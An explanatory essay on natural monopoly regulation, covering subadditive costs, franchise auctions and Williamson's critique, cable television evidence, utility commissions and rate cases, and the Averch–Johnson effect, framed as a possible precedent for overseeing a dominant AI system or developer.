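# Natural monopoly regulation as a precedent for overseeing a dominant AI system or developer

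## What is a natural monopoly, and what can be done about one?

A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can supply all the demand at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Water supply is an example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes under the same streets, and customers would pay for both. Local electricity and gas networks are similar. In the late nineteenth century, governments in the United States began to leave such firms in place and control their prices. Economists have long argued about how well that works.

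The practice bears on the wider question of whether a regulator can restrain a powerful optimizer when competition cannot. An optimizer is anything that chooses its actions to do as well as it can by some objective, and the standard example in economics is a profit-seeking firm. A dominant optimizer is a firm or AI system that pursues an objective so much more capably than any rival that competition does not restrain it. A water company fits that description only loosely, because it owes its position to its pipes rather than to superior capability. It still presents a similar problem, because people depend on it, have no competitor to turn to, and do not share its aims. Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly in the strict sense is a separate question that depends on costs.

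Economists treat the relationship between a public authority and such a firm as one between a principal and an agent. The principal delegates a task to the agent, which usually has better information than the principal and different aims. For example, when a city hires a company to run its waterworks, the city is the principal and the company is the agent.

The company knows how far its costs would fall if its managers tried harder, while the city sees little more than the accounts the company files. This gap is called an information asymmetry. Because of it, a city that sets a price from those accounts may be paying for waste it cannot see.

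### When one firm is cheaper than two

Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, defines the condition by way of a cost function. Let C(q) be the least that a firm can spend to produce a quantity q, and suppose that every firm has the same technology. Cost is subadditive at a total output Q if a single firm can produce Q for less than any group of firms could by dividing it among themselves:

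C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ), where q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ = Q.

A market is a natural monopoly when this inequality holds over the whole range of quantities that buyers might demand.

Subadditivity differs from economies of scale, which means that a firm's average cost falls as its output grows. For a firm with one product, average cost that keeps falling all the way up to Q guarantees subadditivity, but the reverse does not hold, as a small example from Joskow shows. Suppose cost is 1 + q². Average cost is then q + 1/q, which falls until output reaches 1 and rises after that, so economies of scale run out at one unit. If buyers want 1.2 units, one firm can make them for 2.44, while two firms making 0.6 each would spend 2.72 in total. The single firm is past its most efficient size but is still cheaper, because a second firm would have to pay the fixed cost of 1 again. Two firms become cheaper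 only when demand passes √2, or about 1.41 units. At 2 units, for example, two firms spend 4 in total, compared with 5 for a single firm.

The example also shows that whether a market is a natural monopoly depends on its size as well as on the technology firms use. A market can stop being one as it grows, even if firms keep producing in the same way.

Market dominance is different from natural monopoly. A firm may have a market to itself because of a patent, a run of mergers or a better product, even though two firms could serve the same buyers at no extra cost. There may also be two firms running duplicate networks in a market that one could serve for less. Where two firms would cost no more than one, breaking up the monopolist or helping a rival to enter can lower prices at little loss. In a natural monopoly, however, every entrant adds another fixed cost that somebody has to cover. Antitrust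 law is also of limited use against a natural monopoly. As Joskow points out, possessing monopoly power is not in itself illegal in the United States, so the law provides no way to control the prices of a firm whose monopoly grew out of its technology or skill.

### The price that bankrupts the firm

Suppose a firm must spend 100 before it can serve anybody and then 2 per unit, so supplying q units costs it 100 + 2q. If buyers want 50 units, one firm can supply them for 200, or 4 per unit. If two firms split the market, each spends 100 on its own network and together they spend 100 on the units, for a total of 300.

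The marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, is only 2. The efficient price is also 2, because anyone who values a unit at more than 2 is worth serving, and a higher price turns some of those people away. But selling 50 units at 2 brings in 100, against a total cost of 200. The firm loses 100, which is exactly its fixed cost. Selling more units does not help, because a price of 2 covers only the marginal cost and leaves nothing to pay for the network, so the efficient price bankrupts the firm.

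Left alone, the firm will instead set its price too high, by an amount that depends on how buyers respond to price. Suppose they buy 50 units at a price of 4, and 5 fewer for every 1 added to the price. The firm's most profitable price is then 8. In the table, the buyers' gain is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay. The total gain is the buyers' gain plus the firm's profit or minus its loss.

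| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Cost | Profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (marginal cost) | 60 | 120 | 220 | −100 | 360 | 260 |
| 4 (average cost) | 50 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 8 (unregulated) | 30 | 240 | 160 | 80 | 90 | 170 |

Society is 90 worse off under the unregulated price than under the efficient one, mostly because half of the 60 units worth producing are never made. Average-cost pricing reduces this loss to 10.

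Netz (1998), a survey of price regulation, describes the main remedies. The government can order a price of 2 and pay the firm a subsidy of 100, though the taxes that fund the subsidy will distort other markets. It can own the firm, which was historically the usual choice outside the United States. Public ownership removes the shareholders' interest in a price of 8, but at a price of 2 the treasury still has to cover the loss of 100. Or a regulator can order the average-cost price of 4, the lowest single price at which the firm survives. More elaborate tariffs, such as a fixed monthly charge plus 2 per unit, can sometimes do better. To calculate the price of 4, however, the regulator has to know the firm's fixed cost of 100 and its cost of 2 per unit, and the firm has a strong incentive to overstate both.

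### Demsetz's auction

Another remedy appeared to need no regulator. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz observed that the standard argument confused the number of firms that can serve a market at once with the number that can compete for the right to serve it. Scale may leave room for only one supplier, but any number of firms can bid to become that supplier. By his reasoning, the city should auction the monopoly to whichever firm promises customers the lowest price.

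In the example above, a firm that offers to charge 8 will lose to one that offers 7, which will lose to one that offers 6, and so on down to 4, the lowest price that covers a firm's costs. Competition between bidders reveals what the network costs, so the city doesn't have to work it out, which is a large advantage for a poorly informed principal. If the city instead sells the franchise, meaning the exclusive right to serve, to whoever pays the most money up front, bidders will offer up to 80 for it and the winner will then charge customers 8, with the monopoly profit going to the city.

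Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, trace the idea to a time before Demsetz, when the English reformer Edwin Chadwick called in 1859 for "competition for the field" in railroads, gas, water, taxis and burials. Chadwick imagined contractors bidding to supply a whole city with clean water, at a little over two pence per house per week. Demsetz's own example was a state that requires drivers to buy new license plates every year from a manufacturer whose average cost falls with volume. With many bidders and no collusion, the winning price would differ very little from the cost of making a plate.

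Lester Telser, another economist, objected that the auction produces the average-cost price rather than the efficient one. In the example, that shortfall is 10 out of 260. Demsetz replied that efficient pricing was secondary to his argument and that he doubted regulators did any better. A more damaging objection concerned the durability of equipment and uncertainty about the future, which he had set aside as "irrelevant complications" to keep the license plate example simple. He thought neither undermined his argument, since a losing incumbent could transfer its distribution lines to the next winner, and businesses routinely sign long-term contracts without a regulator. Richard Posner, a legal scholar, went further in 1972 and urged cities to auction their cable television franchises.

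### Williamson's reply

In *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, Williamson (1976) complained that economists held regulation in general contempt without distinguishing among the activities that governments regulate. A market arrangement might suit one service and fail badly for another. He restated the argument in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), where he called durability and uncertainty the core of the problem.

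His argument starts from the premise that contracts are incomplete. A complete contract would specify what each party must do, and at what price, in every possible circumstance. Nobody can write one for decades of water or electricity supply, so the city and the winning firm sign a contract with gaps.

The gaps cause trouble as early as the award. A promise to supply at a low price means little until somebody settles how good the service must be, and once quality varies, the lowest price no longer identifies the best bid. Posner proposed letting applicants canvass residents for binding commitments and giving the franchise to the firm with the largest guaranteed receipts. Williamson doubted that residents could judge packages of price and quality in the abstract. He also argued that if one expensive, high-quality package competed with four variants of a cheap one, the expensive package might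 come first simply because the other four split the vote, which would not show that the town preferred it.

The firm must then carry out the contract for years, while its costs drift from what the parties assumed. A price tied to a general index follows those costs only roughly. Reimbursing the firm's actual expenses follows them closely, but it requires audits and removes the reason to economize, which are the same defects critics find in regulation. The firm can also meet the literal terms of its contract while service deteriorates, or say it is close to bankruptcy and ask for better terms. The officials who chose it tend to settle because they don't like to admit a mistake. If bidders foresee all this, the franchise may go to the firm that is best at dealing with city officials rather than to the most efficient producer.

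Demsetz and Posner could answer that a bad supplier will lose the next auction. Much of Williamson's case is that it usually will not, because the incumbent and its challengers no longer bid on equal terms. Suppose the 100 in the running example pays for a network that outlasts the contract. A challenger who has to build its own network needs a price of 4. The incumbent has already built its network, so it gains from any price above 2. It can bid just under 4, win, and keep nearly all of the 100 that it no longer has to spend.

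Posner had foreseen this too, and proposed that a losing incumbent be obliged to sell its plant to the winner at original cost less depreciation. Williamson described several practical difficulties with this. An incumbent can inflate the original cost by buying equipment from its own subsidiary or by booking wages as capital spending. Depreciation is hard to define, particularly when the firm controls how much it spends on maintenance. And since the successor has only an option to buy, it will open with an offer near the scrap value of specialized equipment, which may be a small fraction of the depreciated cost, and the two sides will have to bargain over the difference. The incumbent also has an advantage in its employees, who know the quirks of the equipment and of one another, and who will usually come to terms more easily with an owner they know than with a stranger. The auction among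 many firms therefore turns into a negotiation with one, a change that Williamson named the fundamental transformation.

Williamson accepted that sensible bidders might foresee the advantage and compete it away by offering a price below cost in the first round. But customers would then pay too little at first and too much later, which is a poor way to use the network, and a firm that bids below cost is gambling on terms that the city can still change.

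Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009), an economics blog post, describes the same problem for a French company that runs an African water system on a thirty-year contract. The company has reason to stop maintaining the pipes near the end of the contract if it expects to lose the renewal, and to let the service get worse if the government assures it of renewal. Whatever expiry date the contract sets and whatever the government signals, at least one of these incentives remains.

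Auctions can still work in some industries. Williamson thought they could work for local airlines and possibly for postal delivery, because the government can own the terminals and post offices, while planes and trucks are easy to sell second-hand. They can also work for license plates, since a manufacturer that loses the contract can use its presses for other work. Auctions run into trouble when equipment is long-lived and has no other use, as is the case for most utilities.

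### What happened in cable television

Williamson tested the argument on Oakland, California. As Crocker and Masten summarize the case, the city invited bids in 1970 for a fifteen-year contract to build and run a cable television system, which would go to the firm offering the lowest monthly fee for basic service. Prices for additional channels were left to later agreement. The city protected itself against delay with damages and a right to terminate, but choosing on the basic fee alone encouraged misleading bids and led to a poor award. The city and the company came into conflict over price, quality and timing, and the city proved unable or unwilling to take over the system and transfer it to another operator. Its remaining options were to introduce regulatory controls or tolerate a monopolist.

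Santa Ana, also in California, had a similar experience. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Group W, a Westinghouse subsidiary that had won the franchise for 70,000 households, told the city in early 1984 that it could no longer afford many of the services it had promised. The dispute became an issue in the council elections, where a challenger criticized his opponent for receiving more than $6,000 from Group W and beat him easily.

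Two troubled cities are too few to show how common such problems were, and Williamson said Oakland had more than usual. Robin Prager and Mark Zupan later collected broader evidence, which Crocker and Masten review, and much of it favors the auctions. Prager studied 92 Massachusetts communities that awarded franchises between 1973 and 1981. Most attracted adequate competition, and winners did not systematically break their promises. Zupan used data on 66 cable systems and found lower rates where more firms had competed for the franchise. He attributed most of the renegotiations that operators sought to unforeseen events rather than opportunism.

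Only 7 of 3,516 cable communities nationwide, about one in 500, did not renew with the incumbent. This is consistent with Williamson's argument, but also with incumbents behaving well for fear of losing their franchises. Zupan therefore compared the terms of 59 renewals with those of 66 new franchises signed at the same time. Of the six terms he examined, only channel capacity and the price of the leading pay service differed significantly. Incumbents do not seem to have gained much from their position, which Zupan attributed to penalty clauses, the cities' bargaining power, the threat that a city might take over the service itself, and the incumbents' concern for their reputations.

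Prager's national survey of 221 communities is harder to interpret. She too judged the experience favorable overall, although more than 20 percent reported major disputes, construction delays, mediocre service or other problems. Satisfaction was higher where the award had not been competitive, and lower under state or local rate regulation on five of her eight measures of performance. The first result fits poorly with Demsetz's argument, and the second with that of his critics. Crocker and Masten warn against relying on either result, since towns that expected trouble may have been the ones that chose regulation. More fundamentally, they object that these studies measure how well auctions did, when the dispute is about whether regulation of the same service would have done better. Almost every cable system operated under a franchise, so there were few other systems to compare.

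London Underground put out to tender a thirty-year contract to operate, maintain and renew its electricity distribution network. The equipment was durable and specialized, the kind that worried Williamson, but *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that the problems seen in Oakland did not arise. It may have helped that the buyer was a large organization purchasing for its own use, which knew what it needed far better than a city council choosing for thousands of households.

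### From contracts to commissions

American cities had tried Demsetz's scheme long before he proposed it. According to George Priest (1993), as cited by Crocker and Masten, cities used franchise contracts through most of the nineteenth century to obtain gas, water, electricity, sewers, street railways and telegraph service. The contracts ran for 20 to 30 years, and sometimes for 50, because no company would build a network under a shorter one. They limited prices and set quality requirements. Cities struggled to specify the terms, adapt them and check that companies complied. They tried more detailed contracts, and when those failed too, they turned to looser ones that stated the company's duties in general terms and left prices and particulars to a council subcommittee or a board of arbitrators. By the time the states set up utility commissions (standing public bodies that set a monopolist's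 prices and conditions of service) in the early 1900s, many cities already had something close to one.

Williamson's analysis explains this drift. He described regulation as a highly incomplete long-term contract in which the company can expect a fair return overall and, in exchange, accepts changes to its terms as circumstances change, without fighting over each one. A commission and a utility also expect to deal with each other again, so if the commission values the company's plant too low this year, it can correct the error at the next review. A valuation made when a franchise changes hands is final, which gives each side more reason to fight over it. A city that wants its franchise auction to work for a long-lived network needs people to audit the accounts, test the service and arbitrate disputes, which is most of what a regulator does.

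Some economists, including Gregg Jarrell (1978), have offered a less flattering explanation, which is that the companies themselves wanted state commissions to escape city governments that treated them more harshly. Both explanations can be true, since a commission can solve a contracting problem and still suit the companies it regulates.

Williamson also thought that regulation had drawbacks. Assuring a firm a fair return weakens its incentive to cut costs, and he suspected that regulators tend to extend their powers into matters outside their remit. An assessment of his work by the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics (SIOE) traces his approach to the premise that every feasible form of organization is flawed, so criticism of one is inconclusive until it has been compared with the alternatives for the same activity.

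The balance also depends on the country. In a comparison of telecommunications across several countries, which Crocker and Masten discuss, Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller (1994) found that private utilities kept investing under a regulator only where law and politics restrained the regulator too. Without those restraints, a license with fixed terms attracted more investment than a regulator with discretion. Where legal protection was weakest, state ownership of the network might be the only option.

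## How does a utility commission control a monopolist?

A utility commission estimates what it should cost to serve the public, including a fair profit for investors, and sets prices to bring in that amount. The method developed in the United States between the 1870s and the 1940s, as courts worked out what a government may demand of a private company and what it owes the company in return.

### The power to set a price

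American cities could limit a water or gas company's prices because the company needed permission to dig up their streets. Joskow explains that it was far less clear whether a state could impose prices on a company that had not asked the state for anything, since the Constitution protects private property. The U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) that it could. Illinois had capped the charge for storing grain in Chicago's large warehouses at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn & Scott, a firm that ran one of the warehouses, charged more and refused to take out the license the law required, and a court fined it $100.

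The justices relied on Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that the owner of the only public wharf in a port may charge no more than a reasonable rate, because such property is "affected with a public interest". In Chicago, the grain of seven or eight western states passed through fourteen warehouses on its way east, and the nine firms that controlled them agreed on their rates each year. The Court thought this might amount to a "virtual" monopoly. It held that anyone who puts property to such a use must accept public control while he stays in the business. Owners who thought a legislature had abused this power would have to seek a remedy at the polls, not in the courts.

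Nine firms that agree on a price are not a natural monopoly, but the Court gave more weight to the fact that shippers had no other route. In dissent, Justice Stephen Field thought the principle had no limit. He argued that the public has a greater interest in houses than in grain warehouses, so the same principle would let a legislature set every rent. According to Joskow, until the 1930s the courts generally allowed price regulation only where the product was a necessity and its technology had the features of a natural monopoly. In 1934 the Court upheld a New York board's power to set the price of milk. States have since regulated prices in many industries that fail the older test, including apartment rentals.

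By 1890, the U.S. Supreme Court had decided that federal judges must review the rates that states set, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington note in *Smyth v. Ames*. In the case itself, decided in 1898, stockholders of three railroads challenged the maximum freight rates in a Nebraska statute, and the Court blocked the rates. It held that a price too low to give a company just compensation takes its property without due process of law, and that the company may ask for a fair return on the fair value of the property it uses for the public. The Court also held that customers did not have to pay more than the service was worth, and that a railroad that had borrowed more than its property was worth could not raise its rates to cover the excess.

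### The commission and its bargain

After *Smyth*, somebody had to set a price between those two limits for every company, and reset it whenever costs changed. Legislatures were poorly suited to this because they could change a price only by amending a statute. Several Midwestern states had created railroad commissions in the 1870s, and Massachusetts set up a board to regulate gas companies in 1885. The main shift came in 1907, when Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions broad powers over utilities. By 1920 more than two-thirds of the states had a commission.

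The Cato Institute's *Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* describes Wisconsin's law, which many states copied. The law let the commission fix rates and control additions to a utility's capacity and the issue of its securities. The commission could also replace a company's old franchise with one that had no expiry date and that a city could end only by buying the company's assets. A firm that wanted to enter the market first needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", which allowed the commission to keep rivals out.

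These powers form the basis of an exchange. The company receives an exclusive territory and a reasonable opportunity to earn a fair return. In exchange, it must serve every eligible customer in the territory who will pay the approved price, and it must submit to the commission's control, including by getting approval for price changes and opening its books. The duty to serve is older than the commissions, since English common law had long required innkeepers and carriers to serve all comers at reasonable prices.

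A typical commission has three to seven members, who vote on each major decision. In most states the governor appoints them and the legislature confirms them, but voters elect them in about a dozen states. Commissioners rely on a staff of engineers, accountants, economists and finance specialists. Rules restrict private meetings between commissioners and the parties to a case, so that the arguments take place in public. Joskow warns that commissions often fall short of this design. Staffs may be too small to analyze what companies send them, and commissioners who want another term have to keep politicians or voters content.

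### A rate case, step by step

A commission normally sets prices in a rate case, a proceeding that resembles a trial. Rate cases have no fixed schedule. A company may request one when its costs rise, and a customer group or the commission may start one when the company's profits look too high.

The company usually begins by filing the prices it wants, with sworn written testimony to support them. Netz explains that the figures come from a "test year", typically the latest year with complete data, used as a guide to the years when the new prices will apply. The commission publishes a timetable and the rules of discovery, the process by which the parties obtain each other's documents and data.

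The other parties, which may include the commission's staff, industrial customers and rival firms, file their own testimony, typically 30 to 90 days after the company. In some states a public office also represents consumers, who would otherwise find it hard to organize because each household has little at stake. Discovery and opposing testimony help to close the information gap because the commission can use the work of people with a strong motive to find inflated costs in the company's accounts.

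In many commissions, an administrative law judge conducts the public hearings and recommends a decision. The commissioners then vote on an order, which must be based on the evidence, and a party that objects can appeal to the courts. The parties often settle before the case gets that far.

### From costs to a price

The case has two phases. In the first, the commission decides how much money the company needs to collect in a year, which is called its revenue requirement:

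Revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the capital on which the company may earn a return. Commissions usually measure it as the original cost of the company's plant minus the depreciation customers have already paid. The depreciation term in the formula is the part of the plant's cost that customers repay this year.

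Suppose an electricity company spends $300 million a year on fuel, wages and other operating costs. Its depreciation is $50 million, its taxes are $25 million, and its rate base is $1,000 million. If the commission allows a return of 7.5 percent, the revenue requirement is:

$300m + $50m + $25m + (7.5% × $1,000m) = $450m

If the commission expects customers to buy 3 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is $450 million divided by 3 billion, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the second phase, the commission decides how much of the $450 million households, shops and factories will each pay.

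The 7.5 percent is a weighted average of the returns that the company's lenders and shareholders require. Suppose half the company's capital is debt, on which it pays 5 percent interest, and half is equity, on which shareholders require 10 percent. The average is (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 7.5%. Loan contracts state the interest rate, but no contract states what shareholders require, so each side brings experts to estimate it. If the commission accepted 11 percent instead of 10, the allowed return would rise to 8 percent and customers would pay another $5 million a year. Joskow reports that disputes about the return are mainly over this estimate, and he finds the usual methods surprisingly unsophisticated by the standards of modern finance. Too high an estimate also gives the company a reason to enlarge its rate base, because it may then earn more than its investors require.

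The order fixes the price but leaves the company's profit uncertain. If customers buy only 2.9 billion kilowatt-hours and costs stay the same, revenue is $435 million and $60 million remains for investors instead of $75 million. Lenders still collect their $25 million in interest, so shareholders receive $35 million, a 7 percent return on their $500 million instead of 10 percent.

### Valuing the rate base

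In this example, every extra $100 million in the rate base adds $7.5 million a year to the return, before any change in depreciation. Companies and regulators therefore spent decades fighting over how to value a utility's property. In *Smyth v. Ames*, the Supreme Court had told them to find the property's "fair value" and listed factors to consider, including the original cost, the present cost of construction and the market value of the company's stocks and bonds, but it did not say how much weight to give each. Using market value to set rates is also circular, because a company's shares are worth more when its rates are higher.

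During the inflation of the 1920s, companies wanted regulators to value their plant at what it would cost to rebuild at current prices. They lost interest in that method when prices fell in the 1930s. Joskow adds that some of them sold assets back and forth at inflated prices to raise the valuation. The encyclopedia entry *Fair Return on Fair Value* notes that the fair-value doctrine kept the Supreme Court supervising the details of ratemaking until 1944.

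Justice Louis Brandeis had proposed a simpler rule in a 1923 opinion. The regulator would ask whether an investment was prudent. If it was, customers would repay its original cost in equal yearly installments and pay a return on whatever they had not yet repaid, much as a borrower repays a loan. Take a pump that costs $100 and lasts four years, with a return of 10 percent:

| Year | Rate base at start | Depreciation | Return | Customers pay |
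|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $25 | $10.00 | $35.00 |
| 2 | $75 | $25 | $7.50 | $32.50 |
| 3 | $50 | $25 | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| 4 | $25 | $25 | $2.50 | $27.50 |

If investors discount at 10 percent a year, these payments are worth exactly $100 today, so the investors recover their money plus only the return they require. One drawback of the rule is that the charge depends on the equipment's age. Customers pay $27.50 for the pump in its last year and $35 for an identical replacement the next year. When a company replaces a large plant, the resulting jump in prices, known as rate shock, can cause political trouble for the commission.

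The courts stopped insisting on fair value after the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Federal Power Commission et al. v. Hope Natural Gas Co* in 1944. The Federal Power Commission, which regulated interstate gas sales, had ordered the Hope company to cut its rates. The company claimed a rate base of $66 million, based on what it would cost to build its plant new. The commission gave that method no weight because it was too conjectural. The Court held that judges should look at the total effect of a rate order and leave the method of calculation to the regulator. Anyone who challenges an order must show convincingly that its consequences are unjust and unreasonable. An order will survive if the company can still operate successfully, attract capital and compensate its investors for their risk, even if the return looks meager on a "fair value" basis. The decision left commissions free to use original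 cost, and most did by the end of the Second World War.

### Checking costs and refusing them

The formula depends on figures that come mostly from the company, so commissions require every utility in an industry to keep its books in the same way. A uniform system of accounts prescribes how to value assets, how fast to depreciate them, and how to divide costs between the regulated business and anything else the company does. With common rules, commissions can compare companies and require one with unusually high fuel or construction costs to explain them. Commissions also audit the accounts, can punish false reports, and can ask for information that the accounts don't include, such as records of equipment failures.

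A company's accounts show what it spent but not whether the spending was necessary. A commission can disallow a cost by leaving it out of the revenue requirement, so that shareholders bear it. Some cases are easy, such as Joskow's example of baseball tickets for the chief executive's family. According to Netz, operating costs usually cause little argument, while new plants cause a great deal.

In a prudence review, usually held after a new plant is built, the commission asks whether the plant was necessary and whether it cost more than the alternatives. Most states can require a company to get its capital budget approved in advance, but approval does not guarantee that the plant will enter the rate base. The best-known disallowances concern nuclear power stations, and commissions have let several utilities go bankrupt over them. The risk of a disallowance gives a company a strong reason to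 invest carefully, but it may also make investors reluctant to pay for the next plant.

Commissions also ask whether property is "used and useful", meaning that it currently serves customers. In *San Diego Land & Town Co. v. Jasper* (1903), a case about a water company, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle that a company can demand a return only on the reasonable value of its property while the public is using it. A local board had valued the plant at $350,000 and set rates to bring in $34,442, enough to cover $13,442 in expenses and a 6 percent return of $21,000. The board was already using a simple version of the formula above.

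A plant can pass a prudence review but fail the "used and useful" test. Suppose the electricity company in the example built a $200 million power station when everyone expected demand to grow, but demand then fell and the station now stands idle. If the commission removes it from the rate base, the allowed return falls by $15 million. If the station also accounts for a fifth of the company's depreciation, the company can recover $10 million less in depreciation from customers, and the price drops from 15 cents to about 14.2. Customers stop paying for the station, and shareholders bear the loss even though the decision to build it was reasonable.

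None of these tools fully removes the company's information advantage. Joskow describes older cost reviews as rather arbitrary, though he thinks they became more scientific as commissions learned to compare companies systematically.

### Why delay can save money

A utility's price stays where the last rate case put it, sometimes for years, even if its costs change. Economists call this delay regulatory lag. Critics often describe regulation as if the commission adjusted prices every day to match costs. If it did, each dollar a company saved would reduce its revenue by a dollar.

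Suppose the electricity company cuts its annual operating costs by $10 million soon after an order takes effect. The price remains 15 cents, so its profit rises from $75 million to $85 million a year. If the next rate case comes three years later, the company will have kept $30 million in savings. The commission then reduces the price to about 14.7 cents, and customers receive the $10 million a year from then on. Without the delay, the company might never have looked for the saving.

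The incentive weakens as the next case approaches, because the company keeps a late saving for only a few months. Lag also exposes the company to bad luck. A rise in fuel prices, for example, reduces its profit until a new order takes effect. A company whose profit has fallen can file for a rate case, while one that is doing well has reason to wait and hope that nobody else asks for one. The reward for cutting costs therefore depends on how closely the commission watches profits and how quickly it acts. If the commission responds at once to every increase in profit, it discourages the savings that produce those increases.

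### Testing whether commissions lower prices

For half a century most economists assumed that commissions kept prices down. Stigler and Friedland, in *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), were the first to test this systematically. About a third of the states had no commission in 1920, so they could use data from the early 1920s to compare electricity prices in states with and without one. They adjusted for income, urbanization, fuel prices and the share of power that came from cheap hydroelectric plants.

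They found a difference of less than 5 percent, which was not statistically significant, and a similar result for the amount of electricity sold. They suggested that customers and capital could move too easily for a regulator to have much influence on prices. They called regulatory actions, such as hearings and orders, "conclusive proof, not of effective regulation, but of the desire to regulate" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023).

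Stigler and Friedland's published estimate was wrong. The economist Sam Peltzman went back to the original data, which Friedland had supplied, and reported the result in the Chicago Booth Review's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (1993). Such studies normally represent regulation with a variable equal to 1 in states with a commission and 0 elsewhere, so that its coefficient measures the difference between the two groups. Stigler and Friedland had entered 10 instead of 1, which made the coefficient ten times too small. They had also used common logarithms instead of natural ones, which shrank it by a further factor of 2.3. With both mistakes corrected, the estimates imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half.

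The corrected effect is large but not statistically significant, because prices varied so much between states for other reasons that a difference of this size could have arisen by chance. The original finding that commissions had no effect and the corrected finding that they had a large one are therefore both weak evidence. Before the correction, many economists had accepted the original finding. A 1972 survey by William Jordan, which Peltzman discusses, concluded that regulation had been ineffective in industries that were already monopolies, such as electricity, and had raised prices in industries that would otherwise have been competitive, such as transportation.

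The comparison has other problems that correcting the arithmetic would not fix. Cities in states without a commission could still limit prices through the franchises they granted, so the study may have compared state regulation with city regulation rather than with no regulation. Companies in those states may also have kept their prices down for fear that the legislature would create a commission.

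States also did not adopt commissions at random. In *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995) followed prices over time and allowed prices and regulation to influence each other. Their model suggests that regulators tend to act when falling prices reduce the companies' profits, and that they respond more to the companies' concerns than to consumers'. If so, low prices in regulated states may have helped cause regulation rather than resulted from it, and even the corrected estimate could be misleading.

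Some later research looked at investment instead of prices. A commission might encourage investment by protecting companies from hostile city governments. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, a blog post that reviews this work, concludes that the companies' influence over the commissions apparently outweighed any such benefit.

To show that a regulator has an effect, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Joskow describes three ways to find out: compare places with different rules, compare the same place before and after a change, or build a model of costs and demand and calculate what an unregulated company would have charged. The comparisons can go wrong if something else changed at the same time, and the calculation can go wrong if the model is mistaken. Stigler and Friedland's comparison is no longer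 possible in the United States because every state now has a commission. Much of the newer research compares one method of regulation with another.

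## What happens when profit is tied to capital?

Under rate-of-return regulation, commissions set prices from a utility's costs and its rate base. The utility gets back what it spends on fuel and wages but makes no profit on them. To earn more, it has to own more capital or persuade the commission to allow a higher return. The return investors require before they will fund a firm is called the cost of capital. *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) showed that if the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, the firm tends to use more capital than the cheapest method of production needs. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect.

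Suppose a commission allows a utility 10 percent on its capital, while investors require only 8 percent. Part of the utility's network is overloaded. It can build a plant for $100 million, or it can pay another company $7 million a year under a contract that does the same job. Leaving depreciation and running costs aside, the options compare as follows:

| Per year | Build the plant | Sign the contract |
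|---|---|---|
| What the job really costs | $8m | $7m |
| What customers pay | $10m | $7m |
| What the owner earns above its cost of capital | $2m | $0 |

The contract is cheaper, but the owner prefers the plant. If the commission approves the plant, customers pay $3 million a year more than they would under the contract. Of that, $2 million is extra profit for the owner, and $1 million pays for resources that the contract would have saved.

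### The firm's choice of capital

Averch and Johnson's model has a firm that uses two inputs, capital (K) and labor (L). Its revenue is R(K, L), because the inputs determine how much it can produce and sell. The wage is w, the cost of capital is r and the allowed return is s, which is higher than r. The firm chooses K and L to make its profit as large as possible:

maximize R(K, L) − wL − rK, subject to (R − wL)/K ≤ s

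The second expression is the regulator's limit. The firm's revenue minus wages, divided by its capital, must be no more than s.

To solve the problem, multiply the amount by which the firm would exceed the limit by a number λ (lambda) and subtract it from profit:

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

Here λ measures how much the firm's profit would rise if the regulator let it collect one dollar more than the limit. It lies between 0 and 1 when the limit holds the firm back. At the firm's best choice, a small change in either input makes no difference to this expression. For labor, that gives ∂R/∂L = w, so the firm hires until the last worker adds as much revenue as he costs, just as an unregulated firm would. For capital it gives (1 − λ)∂R/∂K − r + λs = 0, or

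∂R/∂K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

An unregulated firm would stop investing when the last dollar of capital brought in r. The regulated firm keeps investing past that point because the right-hand side is smaller than r. It behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is, while it still pays the full price for labor. *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala, 2014) derives the same condition for a power plant that combines capital with fuel.

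With r at 8 percent, s at 10 percent and λ at two-thirds, the firm acts as if capital cost 4 percent. Suppose $10 million of automatic equipment would save it $600,000 a year in wages. The capital costs $800,000 a year, so the purchase would waste $200,000 a year. But the firm counts the capital at only $400,000 a year, so it buys the equipment.

### Why a lower allowed return does not cure it

Bringing s closer to r reduces what each dollar of plant earns, but *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, lists treating this as a remedy among the common misreadings of the theory. To see why, suppose a utility with K million dollars of plant has 0.16K − 0.0001K² million dollars left each year after it pays its workers, and its cost of capital is still 8 percent. Each row below shows the most profitable amount of plant under a different limit.

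| Allowed return | Plant | Profit above cost of capital | Capital cost the firm acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (firm earns 12%) | $400m | $16m | 8% |
| 11% | $500m | $15m | 6% |
| 10% | $600m | $12m | 4% |
| 9% | $700m | $7m | 2% |

When the limit binds, the firm's profit above its cost of capital is (s − r)K. It can't change s or r, so it increases K until the plant earns no more than the limit allows. Suppose a $500 million plant could earn 11 percent. Under a limit of 10 percent, the firm does better by expanding the plant to $600 million than by giving up part of that return. Under a limit of 9 percent, it expands to $700 million. If s equals r, the firm makes no extra profit whatever it builds, so it has no reason to prefer the cheapest method over any other.

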